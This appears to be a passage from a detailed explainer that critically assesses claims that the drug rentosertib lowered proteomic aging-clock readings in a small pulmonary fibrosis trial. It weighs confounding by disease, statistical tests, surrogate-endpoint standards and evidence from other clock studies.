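The most widely repeated result from the study is a reduction of 2.71 to 3.46 years on the chronological clocks at week 4. Reports disagree about which dose group it came from. Öz and Actu Alt Plus attribute it to the group taking 60 mg once daily, while The Next Web, which rounds it to 2.7–3.5 years, attributes it to the group taking 30 mg twice daily.

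The first version is more likely to be right. In an early reply in the *Peer Review File*, Zhavoronkov wrote that the mortality clocks had not shown an effect in the 60 mg once-daily group, which would explain why the number is restricted to chronological clocks. The mix-up could have happened because 30 mg twice daily gave the most consistent results overall, so a writer could have attached the best-known number to it. But the file doesn't give the reduction in years for either regimen, so the question is unresolved.

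The reports also differ on what the patients' biological age was compared with. Öz describes a reduction, The Next Web says the patients were younger "than expected", and Actu Alt Plus says their blood appeared younger than their real age. The last is the least plausible, because the clocks' estimates of patients' real ages were off by more than five years before anyone took the drug. A comparison with real age would mix that error with the effect of treatment. The figure is more likely a change since the start of the trial, a difference from placebo, or a combination of the two.

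Whichever patients it describes, the number comes from the week with the strongest results, so it probably overstates the effect, as the best lung result in a small trial does. Other combinations of clock and regimen gave different figures, and some models for individual organs gave much larger ones. According to Öz, the researchers did not choose one number as the overall reduction in biological age.

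### Clocks that started years off

Before treatment, the clocks' errors ranged from 5.4 to 16.2 years. These are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than small ones:

error = √(average of (predicted age − actual age)²)

By comparison, Insilico's clock had an average error of 2.68 years in UK Biobank. The two measures differ, but by far too little to explain the gap.

Some error is expected from mortality clocks in patients with a fatal disease, and the chronological clocks tracked the patients' real ages better. The type of sample may also have contributed to the error. ProtAge and PAC were developed using plasma, the liquid part of blood that hasn't clotted. The trial's samples were serum, the liquid left after clotting, although an early draft of the study used both words. Platelets release proteins as blood clots, so levels of some proteins differ between plasma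 and serum even in the same person.

A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* singled out Insilico's own clock for its large error. The clock's bias at different ages can't explain a large error in these patients, whose average age was 67. Galkin and colleagues had found that the clock overestimates age by about two years for people in their fifties and underestimates it by about four years for people in their eighties, but is nearly unbiased for people in their sixties.

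The ages in the clock's training data might explain this. More than half of the people in Insilico's training group were 70 or older, but PAC's developers, who must have used largely the same UK Biobank volunteers, give an age range of 39 to 70. Insilico may have used people's ages at some date well after they gave blood. A clock trained that way would read many years too high for everyone. This is speculation, and there may be a better explanation, but someone should check it, which the released software should make easier.

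A constant error mostly cancels out when two readings from the same patient are compared. If a clock estimates a 65-year-old patient's age as 77 before treatment and 74 at week 4, the change is minus three years, even though both readings are far from the patient's real age. The difference between serum and plasma also mostly cancels out, provided that the hospitals handled every sample in the same way.

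Random variation between blood draws does not cancel, and it matters a great deal in groups of 11. It is also unclear what a "year" means for these patients, because researchers calibrated the clocks on volunteers who were mostly in reasonable health. When a clock is 10 years off in a very sick person, a three-year drop may not correspond to the difference between a typical 70-year-old and a typical 67-year-old. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size in years.

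### Fifty-four tests and a shuffle

Even if rentosertib did nothing, about 5.4 of the 54 tests would be expected to have a *p*-value below 0.10 by chance. The team therefore used *q*-values, which account for the number of tests, and accepted results with a *q*-value below 0.10. On average, about one in ten results accepted this way should be a false positive, or about two of the 21 accepted here.

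A reviewer pointed out that the clocks are related, so the 54 comparisons are not 54 separate pieces of evidence, and asked how many significant results would appear if the drug had no effect. The team answered with a permutation test. They randomly reassigned the treatment labels among the patients, so that someone who had taken 60 mg once daily might count as a placebo patient, and then reran all 54 comparisons. They repeated this many times, keeping each patient's readings together to preserve the correlations between the clocks.

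The shuffled data produced an average of 0.15 significant results, according to the *Peer Review File*, compared with 21 in the real data. An average can be a little misleading here. Because the clocks move together, false positives tend to arrive in clusters, so most shuffles could produce none while a few produce a lot. What matters is how often a shuffle gives 21 or more. The average alone puts a ceiling on that, by a rule called Markov's inequality:

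chance of 21 or more ≤ 0.15 / 21 ≈ 0.7%

At most about 0.7% of the shuffles can have produced 21 or more significant results, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 0.15. This limit holds however strongly the clocks are correlated, and the true share is probably much lower. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the overall shift, though it could still account for some of the 21 results and for the ranking of the regimens.

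Another set of 54 tests in the same study gives an idea of what results look like when there is no effect. At a reviewer's request, the team checked whether patients' body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, was related to how much their predicted age changed. Three tests had a *p*-value below 0.05, close to the 2.7 expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

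The team also repeated its analysis without six people who had adverse events of grade 3 or higher (severe or worse on the usual scale), two of whom were on placebo. The pattern of significant results held, as did the permutation test result, so the shift doesn't depend on those six patients. But a reviewer had recommended a broader check that would also have excluded people with moderate events. The repeated analysis also couldn't account for patients who had quit the trial.

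This last gap limits what the permutation test can show. Shuffling the labels assumes that treatment was the only systematic difference between the groups of the 42 patients. If rentosertib caused patients whose blood would have read older to drop out, those who stayed would look younger on average, and the test could not show that dropout was the reason. With about 10 people per group, a few missing patients could change the results noticeably. But missing patients are unlikely to explain all of the results, because the team measured changes within the people who stayed, and the levels of hundreds of their proteins changed.

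The most plausible explanation is that the drug itself shifted the proteins, but the permutation test doesn't show how it did so. A drug that slowed aging throughout the body and one that only calmed inflammation in scarred lungs would both pass the test.

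## Whether the clocks measured slower aging or a treated lung

Rentosertib almost certainly changed patients' blood, but the clocks could show a younger age whether the drug slowed aging or only made sick people less sick. Many proteins that differ between old and young people also differ between sick and healthy people of the same age. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* called this "the central problem with the study" and saw no remedy except weaker claims.

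### A clock with two proteins

An invented clock makes the problem concrete. It uses two proteins that both rise with age. Lung disease also raises y, but has no effect on x:

predicted age = 50 + 4x + 3y

A patient with x = 2 and y = 5 gets a reading of 73. If a drug eases the disease and lowers y to 4, the reading falls to 70, so the patient looks three years younger even though x hasn't changed. A different drug that lowered x from 2 to 1.25 and left y alone would also produce a reading of 70, so anyone who sees only the reading can't tell the two drugs apart.

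Real clocks probably contain many proteins like y. *Data mining of human plasma proteins* (Lehallier, Shokhirev and colleagues, 2020) analyzed blood from 4,263 people and found that the proteins that rise with age were strongly linked to inflammation. IPF also involves inflammation, and rentosertib reduced both inflammation and scarring in Ren and colleagues' animal experiments. A drug with these effects could lower a clock's reading in patients without slowing their aging.

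The drug also seems to have lowered some proteins linked to the disease. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, reports that blood levels of COL1A1, a building block of collagen, and FAP, a marker of active fibroblasts, fell in the phase 2a trial. A reviewer had named COL1A1 as an IPF marker that the clocks might use. The same reviewer suggested checking how closely the clocks' main proteins track IPF severity, or testing the clocks on another age-related lung disease, such as COPD. Zhavoronkov offered other analyses instead and said suitable data on other lung diseases were rare.

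Results from Insilico's own clock suggest how far illness can move a reading. Galkin and colleagues found that severe COVID-19 patients measured 2.77 years older than healthy people, a gap about as large as the widely reported drop with rentosertib. Nobody ages almost three years during an infection. Some of the gap may have existed beforehand, since frail people are more likely to become severely ill, but the infection itself is the more obvious cause.

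The company's case for testing aging drugs in IPF makes it even harder to tell slower aging from a treated lung. *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* (Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and colleagues, 2025) calls IPF the most closely aligned with aging of the 13 diseases it scored. A successful treatment will look more like rejuvenation when the disease itself closely resembles aging.

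Galkin and colleagues found less resemblance. They used a generative model to produce typical patterns of gene activity for IPF and for an aging lung. The IPF pattern had 96 genes and the aging pattern 93. They shared only 15, and eight of those changed in opposite directions. The team concluded that IPF disrupts normal aging rather than just speeding it up. If so, researchers should be able to find proteins that mark one and not the other. But these patterns came from a model, not from patients. The article is also inconsistent about the gene COL1A1, which is listed in its table as less active in IPF and more active in aging, but described the other way around in its discussion.

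### Lung function and predicted age

Zhavoronkov's main argument for an effect beyond the lungs was that change in FVC and change in predicted age were only weakly correlated. The patients whose breathing improved were often not the ones for whom the age predicted from their blood fell, so he concluded that better health did not fully explain the lower predicted ages. A reviewer answered that FVC is an incomplete measure of health, since a patient's inflammation could subside and metabolism recover without a change in lung volume, and both would lower predicted age.

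Measurement error weakens the argument further, because noise in either quantity pulls a correlation toward zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of FVC change × reliability of clock change)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, and the reliabilities (the share of the variation between patients that is real) are 40% for FVC change and 50% for clock change. The observed correlation would then be 0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.31. Lung improvement would account for about half of the true variation in clock change (0.7²), but only about a tenth of the observed variation. The reliabilities are guesses, but they are not unreasonably low for a 12-week trial in which a patient on placebo apparently gained about 650 mL of FVC.

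Zhavoronkov told the reviewers that the team had no FVC measurements from the middle of the trial. The team therefore couldn't compare the clock readings at week 4, when the effect peaked, with lung function at week 4.

Even if the correlation were truly weak, a third explanation would remain. Rentosertib might directly reduce inflammation throughout the body without healing the lungs or slowing aging. Patients' blood would then look younger regardless of how their breathing changed. That could still be good for them, and chronic inflammation is one of the hallmarks of aging, but a drug can suppress inflammation for as long as someone takes it without changing anything else about aging.

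### Counting shared proteins

The team also found that the proteins rentosertib changed appeared much more often among the clocks' inputs than among known markers of fibrosis, and Zhavoronkov offered this as evidence of an effect on aging. A reviewer called the argument circular. Clocks use proteins that change with age, and many of those also change with health, so any drug that improves health will probably affect many of them. Zhavoronkov agreed and removed the analysis from the paper.

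Another, simpler flaw in the comparison was that clocks use far more proteins than a typical list of fibrosis markers contains. Rentosertib changed 11.5% of the proteins on the panel. If those changes had been distributed at random, they would still have included about 23 of the 204 proteins in ProtAge and about two on a list of 20 fibrosis markers. This tenfold difference would come from the lengths of the lists, not from any connection to aging. Zhavoronkov had conceded in his first reply that a count of proteins alone was not enough.

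Zhavoronkov also told one reviewer that the small overlap with fibrosis markers was a sign that the drug did more than treat fibrosis. When another reviewer complained that proteins known to predict how IPF progresses barely appeared among the paper's main findings, he replied that a small overlap need not mean low relevance to the disease. That reply is right, since one or two proteins can matter a great deal in fibrosis, but it weakens his argument to the first reviewer.

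The *Peer Review File* also reports that when the team added patients' actual ages to its statistical models, only 14 proteins varied significantly with age among the 42 patients. Rentosertib affected one of them, MXRA8. A drug that changed 11.5% of proteins at random would be expected to change 1.6 of the 14, so rentosertib showed no special tendency to act on the proteins that tracked age in these patients. This is weak evidence, because a group of 42 people mostly around the same age can reveal only the strongest age effects. But the comparison does not rely on an aging pattern from healthy volunteers, and it does not support an effect on aging.

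The team also grouped the changed proteins by how they interact. For both 30 mg twice daily and 60 mg once daily, the largest groups were involved in immunity and the remodeling of the matrix around cells, which Zhavoronkov interpreted as antifibrotic activity. Only 30 mg twice daily also changed a group involved in metabolism, including the handling of cholesterol and the antioxidant glutathione. This is the most interesting hint of a broader effect, but it comes from about 11 patients, and metabolism can also recover when a serious disease eases.

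### The comparison with UK Biobank

In the one comparison that remained after review, the team used 55,319 UK Biobank profiles to estimate how each protein normally changes with age, then checked whether it changed in the opposite direction on rentosertib. For example, a protein that rises with age but fell in treated patients counted as moving in a younger direction. In patients on 30 mg twice daily, the changes tended to oppose normal aging. Zhavoronkov called the correlation weak but statistically significant, and the paper presents the finding as correlational.

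Weak correlations easily become significant when there are thousands of proteins. If the comparison used all 2,841, the usual test would call any correlation above about 0.037 significant:

1.96 / √2,841 ≈ 0.037

A correlation of that size explains about 0.1% of the variation. Its statistical significance might also be overstated, because the usual test assumes that the proteins vary independently, and proteins measured in the same few patients tend to rise and fall together.

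The reviewer objected that UK Biobank volunteers are generally healthy, while IPF alters protein levels throughout the blood. If IPF and aging both raise inflammatory proteins, for example, successful treatment will lower them, and the comparison will show a change opposite to normal aging.

Zhavoronkov defended the analysis as "complementary and non-circular" because it doesn't depend on which proteins the clocks use. That is too generous.

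A clock's weights come from data on how proteins vary with age, and for at least five of the six clocks those data came from UK Biobank. A drug that lowers those clocks has mostly moved heavily weighted proteins in the opposite direction to their usual change with age in UK Biobank, so it will tend to pass a test based on the same volunteers. The number of profiles also matches the 55,319 people on whom Insilico trained its own clock. The two analyses aren't identical, because a clock's weights differ from each protein's simple trend with age, but the second adds little independent evidence.

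According to The Next Web, which called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", the team also showed that the placebo group followed a normal aging trajectory while the 30 mg twice-daily group reversed it. The placebo result may favor the explanation that the clocks measured a treated lung. Twelve weeks of normal aging should barely change anyone's proteins, and a group of about 10 people is far too small to detect such a slight change. If the placebo patients visibly drifted in an older direction, the most likely reason is that their lung disease got worse. Worsening IPF would then look like aging on this measure, and improving IPF would look like rejuvenation.

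The most useful comparison would have been with a different lung drug. If pirfenidone or nintedanib lowered the same clocks by a similar amount, almost nobody would call the result an effect on aging. Zhavoronkov looked for such data and found none he could use. Pirfenidone researchers had measured lung proteins with a different technology, nintedanib researchers had worked on stomach cancer cells, and another dataset covered too few proteins. He wasn't avoiding the comparison, but without it the paper can't show which effects are specific to rentosertib.

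### The best regimen for lungs and the best for clocks

FVC improved most in patients taking 60 mg once daily, while the clocks responded most consistently to 30 mg twice daily. An early version of the paper treated this difference as a sign that rentosertib's effect on aging was separate from its effect on fibrosis. This is reasonable, since a drug that lowers predicted age only by healing lungs should lower it most in the patients whose lungs heal most.

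A reviewer found the pattern paradoxical, because the paper also describes IPF as involving accelerated aging, and asked for a stronger justification. Zhavoronkov accepted that noise could explain the pattern and stopped presenting it as proof of two mechanisms. The paper now describes it as an observation that clock results can differ from clinical results.

Noise is a very plausible reason that the lung and clock results rank the regimens differently, because neither ranking is reliable. The difference is also less clear-cut if Öz is right that the best-known clock result, a reduction of about three years, came from 60 mg once daily, which was also the best regimen for the lungs.

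Zhavoronkov wrote that the mortality clocks showed no effect in the 60 mg once-daily group, which fits poorly with the treated-lung explanation. IPF is often fatal, so those clocks should respond when patients' lungs improve. Perhaps the lungs improved less than their average FVC suggests, or 11 people were too few for the clocks to detect the improvement. Either way, nobody yet understands these clocks well enough to tell from their readings what the drug did.

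### The peak at week 4

A drug that stopped aging completely would spare patients only four weeks of aging by week 4, or about 0.08 years. For predicted age to fall by three years in that time, the drug would have to reverse aging at about 39 times its normal speed. The clocks much more plausibly responded to something that can change within days or weeks, such as inflammation. The drug might also slow aging, but an effect that gradual would be far too small to see in this trial.

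After week 4 the readings stopped falling, and on many clocks they rose partway back. Öz suggests that the body may have adapted to the drug, patients may have needed a different dosing schedule, or the clocks may have reached the limit of what they could detect. The reviewers raised two more possible explanations, noise and harm from the drug.

Cells often adapt to drugs that block a signaling protein by compensating through other pathways. Zhavoronkov proposed this kind of compensation, and a reviewer asked for experiments to support it, but the team could not run them on these patients. Zhavoronkov also called for studies of intermittent dosing and cited TRIIM, an earlier trial targeting the thymus, as a precedent for a clock effect weakening. A reviewer replied that TRIIM enrolled healthy men, so it is weak evidence about people with IPF.

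That reviewer also asked why a drug that modified aging would lose its effect while patients were still taking it. Continued treatment should produce a lasting or growing benefit, so part of the week 4 signal may have been noise. The reviewer suggested dropouts between blood draws as another possible cause. That is unlikely within the substudy, because all 42 people completed the trial and Zhavoronkov first described the group as having protein data from every blood draw.

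One reviewer asked whether the rising readings meant that continued treatment was harmful, and Zhavoronkov added this possibility to the paper's discussion. Another asked the team to look for signs of cell stress at week 12. The panel measured too few of the relevant proteins for most such tests. The team could score only 145 of the 1,787 pathways in Reactome, a standard database, and only one of those 145 concerned cell stress. At week 12, proteins in that pathway had risen significantly with 30 mg twice daily (*q* = 0.019), but not with 60 mg once daily.

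Zhavoronkov called the stress result inconclusive and left it out of the main text. It probably is inconclusive, because a stress response can protect cells as well as signal damage, and one pathway in one group proves very little. But it appeared in the regimen with the best clock results, as those results were fading, and the paper would have been better for including it.

He favored the explanation that the benefit lasted but the clocks did not detect it, since only 5 to 9% of the protein changes were transient. He argued that clocks built to track slow, cumulative aging might respond differently to a drug's short-term effects.

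The 5 to 9% figure shows that the drug kept affecting the blood, but the effect may not have held steady. A protein can return most of the way to its starting level and still differ significantly from it. In the two-protein clock, suppose y falls from 5 to 4 by week 4 and then rises to 4.6 by week 12. The clock's reading falls from 73 to 70 and then rises to 71.8, but y is still below its starting level and could count as a lasting change. If a few heavily weighted proteins behaved this way, they could produce the partial return even if nothing was wrong with the clocks.

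Blaming the clocks also weakens the overall argument. If they respond unreliably to a drug's short-term effects, the week 4 readings are no more trustworthy than the week 12 readings, and it would be inconsistent to discount the clocks when the readings rise but rely on them when they fall.

### The 29 patients left out

The analysis covers 42 of the 71 trial participants, and Zhavoronkov's account of how they were selected changed during review. At first he said that the trial protocol had specified the selection in advance and limited it to patients who completed the trial without a severe adverse event forcing them to stop. One reviewer accepted this answer. Another was more worried after reading it, because a bad reaction to the drug might be the kind of biological response the study needed to capture.

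How much bias the 29 missing patients create depends on why each is missing. A patient who didn't want researchers to study their proteins creates little bias, but one who stopped because of liver toxicity or worsening breathing could create a lot. The seven who stopped for liver toxicity are probably among the 29, which leaves up to 22 whose absence may or may not bias the result.

Leaving such patients out also makes it harder to tell slower aging from a treated lung. People who finish a trial tend to tolerate the drug and be doing reasonably well, so successful treatment of IPF would be easiest to see in their blood. A table comparing the 42 with the other 29 on lung function, side effects and reasons for leaving would show how serious the problem is, and would need no new blood samples.

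### Measurements the trial lacks

Better data on the same patients could have narrowed the possibilities, but the trial was designed to measure safety and breathing and didn't collect them. The investigators have no lung biopsies from the patients, so they couldn't check whether the tissue had fewer senescent cells. Zhavoronkov also had no way to recruit healthy Chinese people of different ages for comparison, which would have helped separate the proteins that change with age from those that change with IPF.

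The trial also didn't collect data for epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical tags on DNA. Agreement between epigenetic and proteomic clocks would be more convincing than agreement among six clocks that use the same proteins. *Telomere integrity, epigenetic aging, and genetic burden shape biological aging trajectories* describes a study that applied seven epigenetic clocks to IPF patients before any treatment and after a year of it, and measured their telomeres, the chromosome caps that shorten with age. Before-and-after data like these on existing drugs would provide the comparison that rentosertib lacks.

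The protein panel doesn't measure TNIK, the kinase the drug targets, so a reviewer asked whether it included any protein that TNIK acts on, which could stand in for it. Zhavoronkov cited earlier laboratory tests by Ren and colleagues and indirect signs in the patients' proteins. The tests show that the drug can bind TNIK, but not how much TNIK it blocked in patients or whether another kinase caused the changes in their blood.

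To assess senescence, the team used SenMayo, a list of genes associated with senescent cells. They ranked the patients' proteins by how much their levels had changed and tested whether the proteins encoded by the listed genes clustered among those that fell. A reviewer objected that SenMayo came from gene activity in bone biopsies and that nobody had validated it for proteins in serum. Zhavoronkov answered that researchers often use such lists across tissues, that the earlier cell experiments had also used SenMayo, and that he had added other senescence lists, which gave similar results. Another reviewer considered this pragmatic given the available tools.

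Using several lists reduces the risk that the result reflects something specific to bone. But immune cells in an inflamed lung release many of the same inflammatory substances as senescent cells, so a fall in blood levels of these substances could mean that senescent cells were releasing less or that the lung disease had eased. One reviewer asked the authors to say that the results were "consistent with" senomorphic activity, not that they confirmed it, and the authors softened the claim.

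### Whether a clock has to be causal

These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether a clock must capture the causes of aging. A reviewer for *Nature*, which considered the paper before *Nature Biotechnology*, wrote that there was little evidence that protein clocks capture these causes and not just the side effects of aging. Mitteldorf (2020) illustrates the danger with software that estimates people's ages from photographs to within about three and a half years. That software would rate facelifts and hair dye as the best anti-aging treatments, even though neither slows aging.

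Some of the proteins that change with age do seem to contribute to aging. Lehallier and colleagues searched the literature on 529 such proteins and found that at least 64 (12%) can affect lifespan in an animal model. This is probably an underestimate, since researchers have not tested most proteins this way. But clock builders choose proteins because they predict age or death, so a typical clock will include some that contribute to aging and others that only change with it. Some may even be part of the body's defenses. Zhavoronkov accepts that clocks can't separate harmful changes from compensatory ones. A drug could therefore, in principle, lower a clock's reading by suppressing a useful response.

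Another reviewer thought that requiring causality was too strict, and that a biomarker can be useful if it is reproducible, technically robust and predictive of meaningful outcomes across settings. *Nature Biotechnology*'s editors also set the requirement aside.

This more lenient standard is right for many purposes. A doctor who wants to know which patients are at risk doesn't need to know why a protein predicts death. Judging a drug requires a stricter standard. The photograph software would predict health quite well in people who leave their faces alone, but it would fail as soon as someone had a facelift. When a drug lowers an aging clock's reading, the people taking it have to stay healthier or live longer as a result, though not everything the clock measures has to be a cause of aging. The rentosertib trial was too short to test for those benefits.

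Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, says the authors were appropriately careful about whether the drug modified aging or only made the disease look younger. They added much of that caution during review. The manuscript's earlier title reported "attenuation of aging signatures" in the trial data. By publication, Zhavoronkov had recast the study as a blueprint for including aging clocks in disease trials and had removed or toned down the claims about slowing aging in people. The reviewer who had pressed hardest on whether the clocks had only measured a treated lung then judged the paper technically sound and said the authors had resolved the concerns "mainly by backtracking on their claims".

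## What other human studies show about aging clocks as trial endpoints

An aging clock can serve as a surrogate endpoint only if the change a treatment causes in people's readings reliably predicts the treatment's effect on their health. Researchers often defend clocks with weaker evidence, either that people with older readings die sooner or that a treatment lowers the readings. Both can be true of a clock that doesn't predict whether the treatment improves health.

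### Predicting an outcome and standing in for it

The statistician Ross Prentice set out the best-known criteria for a surrogate in 1989. The treatment has to affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. The hardest requirement is that the surrogate captures the treatment's entire effect. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning whether the patient took the drug should add nothing to the forecast:

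P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose a drug lowers a patient's reading on a mortality clock from 75 to 72. If the clock is a valid surrogate, that patient should have the same risk of death as an untreated person whose reading is 72. If the drug also harms the heart in a way that doesn't affect the proteins the clock measures, the patient's real risk is higher and the clock has failed as a surrogate.

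Few measurements meet this standard exactly, so statisticians often check across many trials whether the drugs that changed the surrogate most also helped patients most. Hip bone density does well on this test. Across trials of osteoporosis drugs, the gain in bone density explained about 73% of the variation in how much the drugs reduced hip fractures. Showing this required large trials that typically followed 5,000 to 10,000 women for three to five years.

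Heart rhythm drugs are the classic example of a misleading surrogate endpoint. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats effectively. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned 1,498 heart attack survivors to one of these drugs or a placebo, after confirming that the drugs suppressed their extra beats. Over an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Although the drugs suppressed the extra beats, they could also set off fatal rhythms in damaged hearts.

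### What proteomic clocks predict

There is little doubt that proteomic clocks predict death and disease. ProtAge's developers followed their UK Biobank volunteers for 11 to 16 years. *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases* reports that each extra year of age gap (predicted age minus actual age) went with a 16% higher rate of Alzheimer's disease (a hazard ratio of 1.16), a 12% higher rate of dementia of any kind and a 10% higher rate of chronic kidney disease. The 5% of people with the largest gaps had 3.6 times the risk of death of the 5% with the smallest. Undiagnosed illness probably doesn't explain all of this, because larger gaps also went with frailty and slower reactions among 20,315 people who were never diagnosed with any of the 26 diseases studied.

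Other clocks give similar results in other populations. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases* (Robinson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested five clocks in 17,473 people from EPIC, a European study of diet and disease with up to 28 years of follow-up. These clocks use SomaScan, a competitor to the Olink platform. Each standard deviation increase in the age gap was associated with a 27% to 37% higher death rate, depending on the clock. The average of the five clocks had a slightly stronger association, at 42% per standard deviation, or about 13% per year of the gap. It also predicted death in Whitehall II, a long-running study of British civil servants in which 1,643 of 6,240 participants died, with a 32% higher death rate per standard deviation.

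The averaged clock improved forecasts of death only modestly, though. Robinson and colleagues scored their forecasts with the concordance index, roughly the share of pairs of people in which a model correctly predicts who will die first. Guessing scores 0.5, and age and sex alone scored 0.71. Adding either the averaged clock or familiar risk factors such as smoking, weight and exercise raised the score to 0.73. Adding both raised it to 0.74.

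The clocks also differ in which traits raise a person's estimated age. Correlations between their age gaps ranged from 0.35 to 0.63, and only nine proteins appeared in all five. A higher body mass index was associated with an older reading on two of the clocks but a younger one on another, probably because that clock's developers trained it on older people, who tend to lose weight as they age. A weight-loss drug could therefore appear to slow aging on one clock and speed it up on another.

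Single-organ clocks are even harder to interpret. As one would expect, a kidney clock tracked kidney disease more closely than stroke. In about 4,000 people in China, *Proteomic organ-specific signatures, ageing traits, disease risks and genetic architecture* (2026) found that each extra year on the clock was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.19 for chronic kidney disease and 1.03 for stroke. Results for the brain are harder to reconcile. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* reports that brain aging had the strongest link to death of any organ, but the brain clock that Robinson and colleagues tested did not predict dementia or Parkinson's disease. Xiao and colleagues warn that differences in platforms, populations and modeling may limit how well findings from one clock apply elsewhere.

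The rentosertib result is also large compared with the differences between groups in these cohorts. On the averaged clock in EPIC, heavy smokers measured about 14 months older than people who had never smoked. On ProtAge, one of the clocks in the rentosertib analysis, people in their forties with four or more lifetime diagnoses measured 1.5 years older than people with none. The widely reported drop in biological age with rentosertib, roughly three years within four weeks, is about twice as large as either difference. A month on the drug is very unlikely to have done more for patients than a lifetime of not smoking, so the comparison adds to the doubt about what a clock's "year" means in very sick people.

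It is tempting to turn the cohort figures into a forecast anyway. If each year of the gap goes with a 13% higher death rate, a drug that lowered readings by three years might seem to cut deaths by about a third:

1 − 1/1.13³ ≈ 31%

The same reasoning would have predicted fewer deaths in CAST. The hazard ratios come from one blood sample per person, so they show that people with younger readings live longer, but not that lowering a person's reading extends their life.

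### Fifty-one studies of treatments

Much of the evidence on whether treatments change clock readings comes from epigenetic clocks, because many studies have collected the DNA data they need. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies with 3,128 samples and calculated the same 16 clocks for each. The treatments ranged from diets and supplements to metformin, semaglutide, hyperbaric oxygen and gene therapy.

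On average, treatments lowered clock readings by 0.06 standard deviations. One standard deviation is about five years on several widely used clocks, so this is a drop of three or four months in estimated age. Drugs had a larger average effect, equivalent to almost six months. Nineteen treatments lowered readings across the set of clocks and five raised them. After correction for multiple testing, 13 of the decreases and three of the increases remained significant. About half of the treatments had no clear effect.

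The clocks that predict mortality or the pace of aging responded most consistently. DunedinPACE, which estimates how fast a person is aging, fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one. The older Horvath and Hannum clocks, which predict chronological age, rose in some studies and fell in others without a clear pattern. The choice among the more consistent clocks also matters a lot, because they tended to respond to different interventions. GrimAgeV2, a mortality clock, fell in eight of 14 drug studies but changed in only one lifestyle study, while DunedinPACE fell in eight of 15 lifestyle studies and responded to fewer drugs. *Turning back time*, a 2026 survey of newer epigenetic clocks, reports that an earlier version of GrimAge responded in 38% of the 21 interventions that measured it and DunedinPACE in 36% of 25.

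Anti-TNF drugs, which block an inflammatory signal in diseases such as arthritis, gave some of the most convincing results. They lowered age readings on nearly all of the newer clocks by similar amounts in more than one study. Two versions of the Mediterranean diet also lowered readings on similar sets of clocks. The five studies of senolytic drugs were much less consistent: some readings rose while others fell in the same people.

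Clocks may also miss real benefits. Quitting smoking is one of the best-proven ways to live longer, but it lowered only one of the more reliable newer clocks. Gastric bypass surgery lowered none of them, though it improved a separate score for metabolism. The studies may have been too small or too short to detect a change. Even so, a company that relied on these clocks to choose treatments could have abandoned some good ones.

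The clocks responded much more strongly in sick people. In the 10 studies of patients with a disease, one low-noise mortality clock, PCPhenoAge, fell by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, or about a year and a half. In the 41 studies of healthy people, no clock's average fall was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that sick people have more room to improve, which is plausible, but the pattern would also appear if the clocks mainly measured illness. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that GrimAgeV2 includes an estimate of C-reactive protein, a standard marker of inflammation, and so can fall because a patient is less inflamed. An anti-TNF drug could lower it just by treating arthritis. For a company that wants to sell a geroprotector to healthy people, the results in healthy people matter more, and they are discouraging.

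The comparison has two other weaknesses. For each treatment, the team compared readings before and after without subtracting the change in an untreated group. Four separate control datasets reassuringly showed no significant shift overall, but they can't replace a placebo group in each study. The team also assumed that a responsive clock's readings should fall across treatments that researchers hope will slow aging, but nobody has shown that those treatments do so in people. A clock that correctly showed no change after an ineffective supplement would count as unresponsive.

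### Trials that reported younger people

CALERIE is one of the stronger trials with clock results because it was randomized, fairly large and long. It assigned 218 adults aged 21 to 50 either to eat less or to eat as usual for two years. *Scientists Are Trying to Define What 'Reversing Aging' Really Means* (Öz, 2026) reports that the pace of aging slowed slightly as measured by DunedinPACE, but PhenoAge and GrimAge did not change significantly. *Biomarkers of Aging for the Identification and Evaluation of Longevity Interventions* (Moqri, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) lists PhenoAge among the measures that fell, but this was a different version, which uses ordinary blood chemistry instead of DNA.

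Smaller trials have reported larger effects. One randomized trial tested an eight-week program of diet, exercise, stress management and supplements in 44 men aged 50 to 72. Moqri and colleagues give the result as a drop of 3.2 years on the Horvath clock, about the same as the rentosertib figure. Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, then applied 11 more clocks to data from 19 participants. None fell significantly, including a less noisy version of the Horvath clock. The same was true in two other studies, one of a low-carbohydrate diet with exercise and one of folic acid with vitamin B12. Each analysis had only 14 to 30 people, so the extra clocks could have missed a modest effect, but at least one should have shown a real three-year drop in the men's biological age.

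TRIIM, the thymus trial that Zhavoronkov cited to the reviewers, is even smaller and had no control group. In 2019 Fahy and colleagues reported giving nine healthy men aged 51 to 65 growth hormone, the hormone DHEA and metformin for a year. They hoped to regrow the thymus, an organ that produces immune cells and shrinks with age. By the end, the men's average epigenetic age was about 1.5 years lower than at the start, or 2.5 years lower than it would normally have been by then. A two-year improvement on GrimAge lasted at least six months after treatment ended.

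That persistence is encouraging, but a trial of nine men without a placebo group can't show that the treatment caused it. TRIIM is also an odd precedent for rentosertib, because the fall sped up in the last three months of treatment, while rentosertib's effect faded when patients were still taking it. A follow-up called TRIIM-X planned to enroll 85 people and use GrimAge as a primary outcome. In 2023, Moqri and colleagues listed its results as not yet reported, along with those of a trial of topical rapamycin that had an epigenetic clock as its primary outcome.

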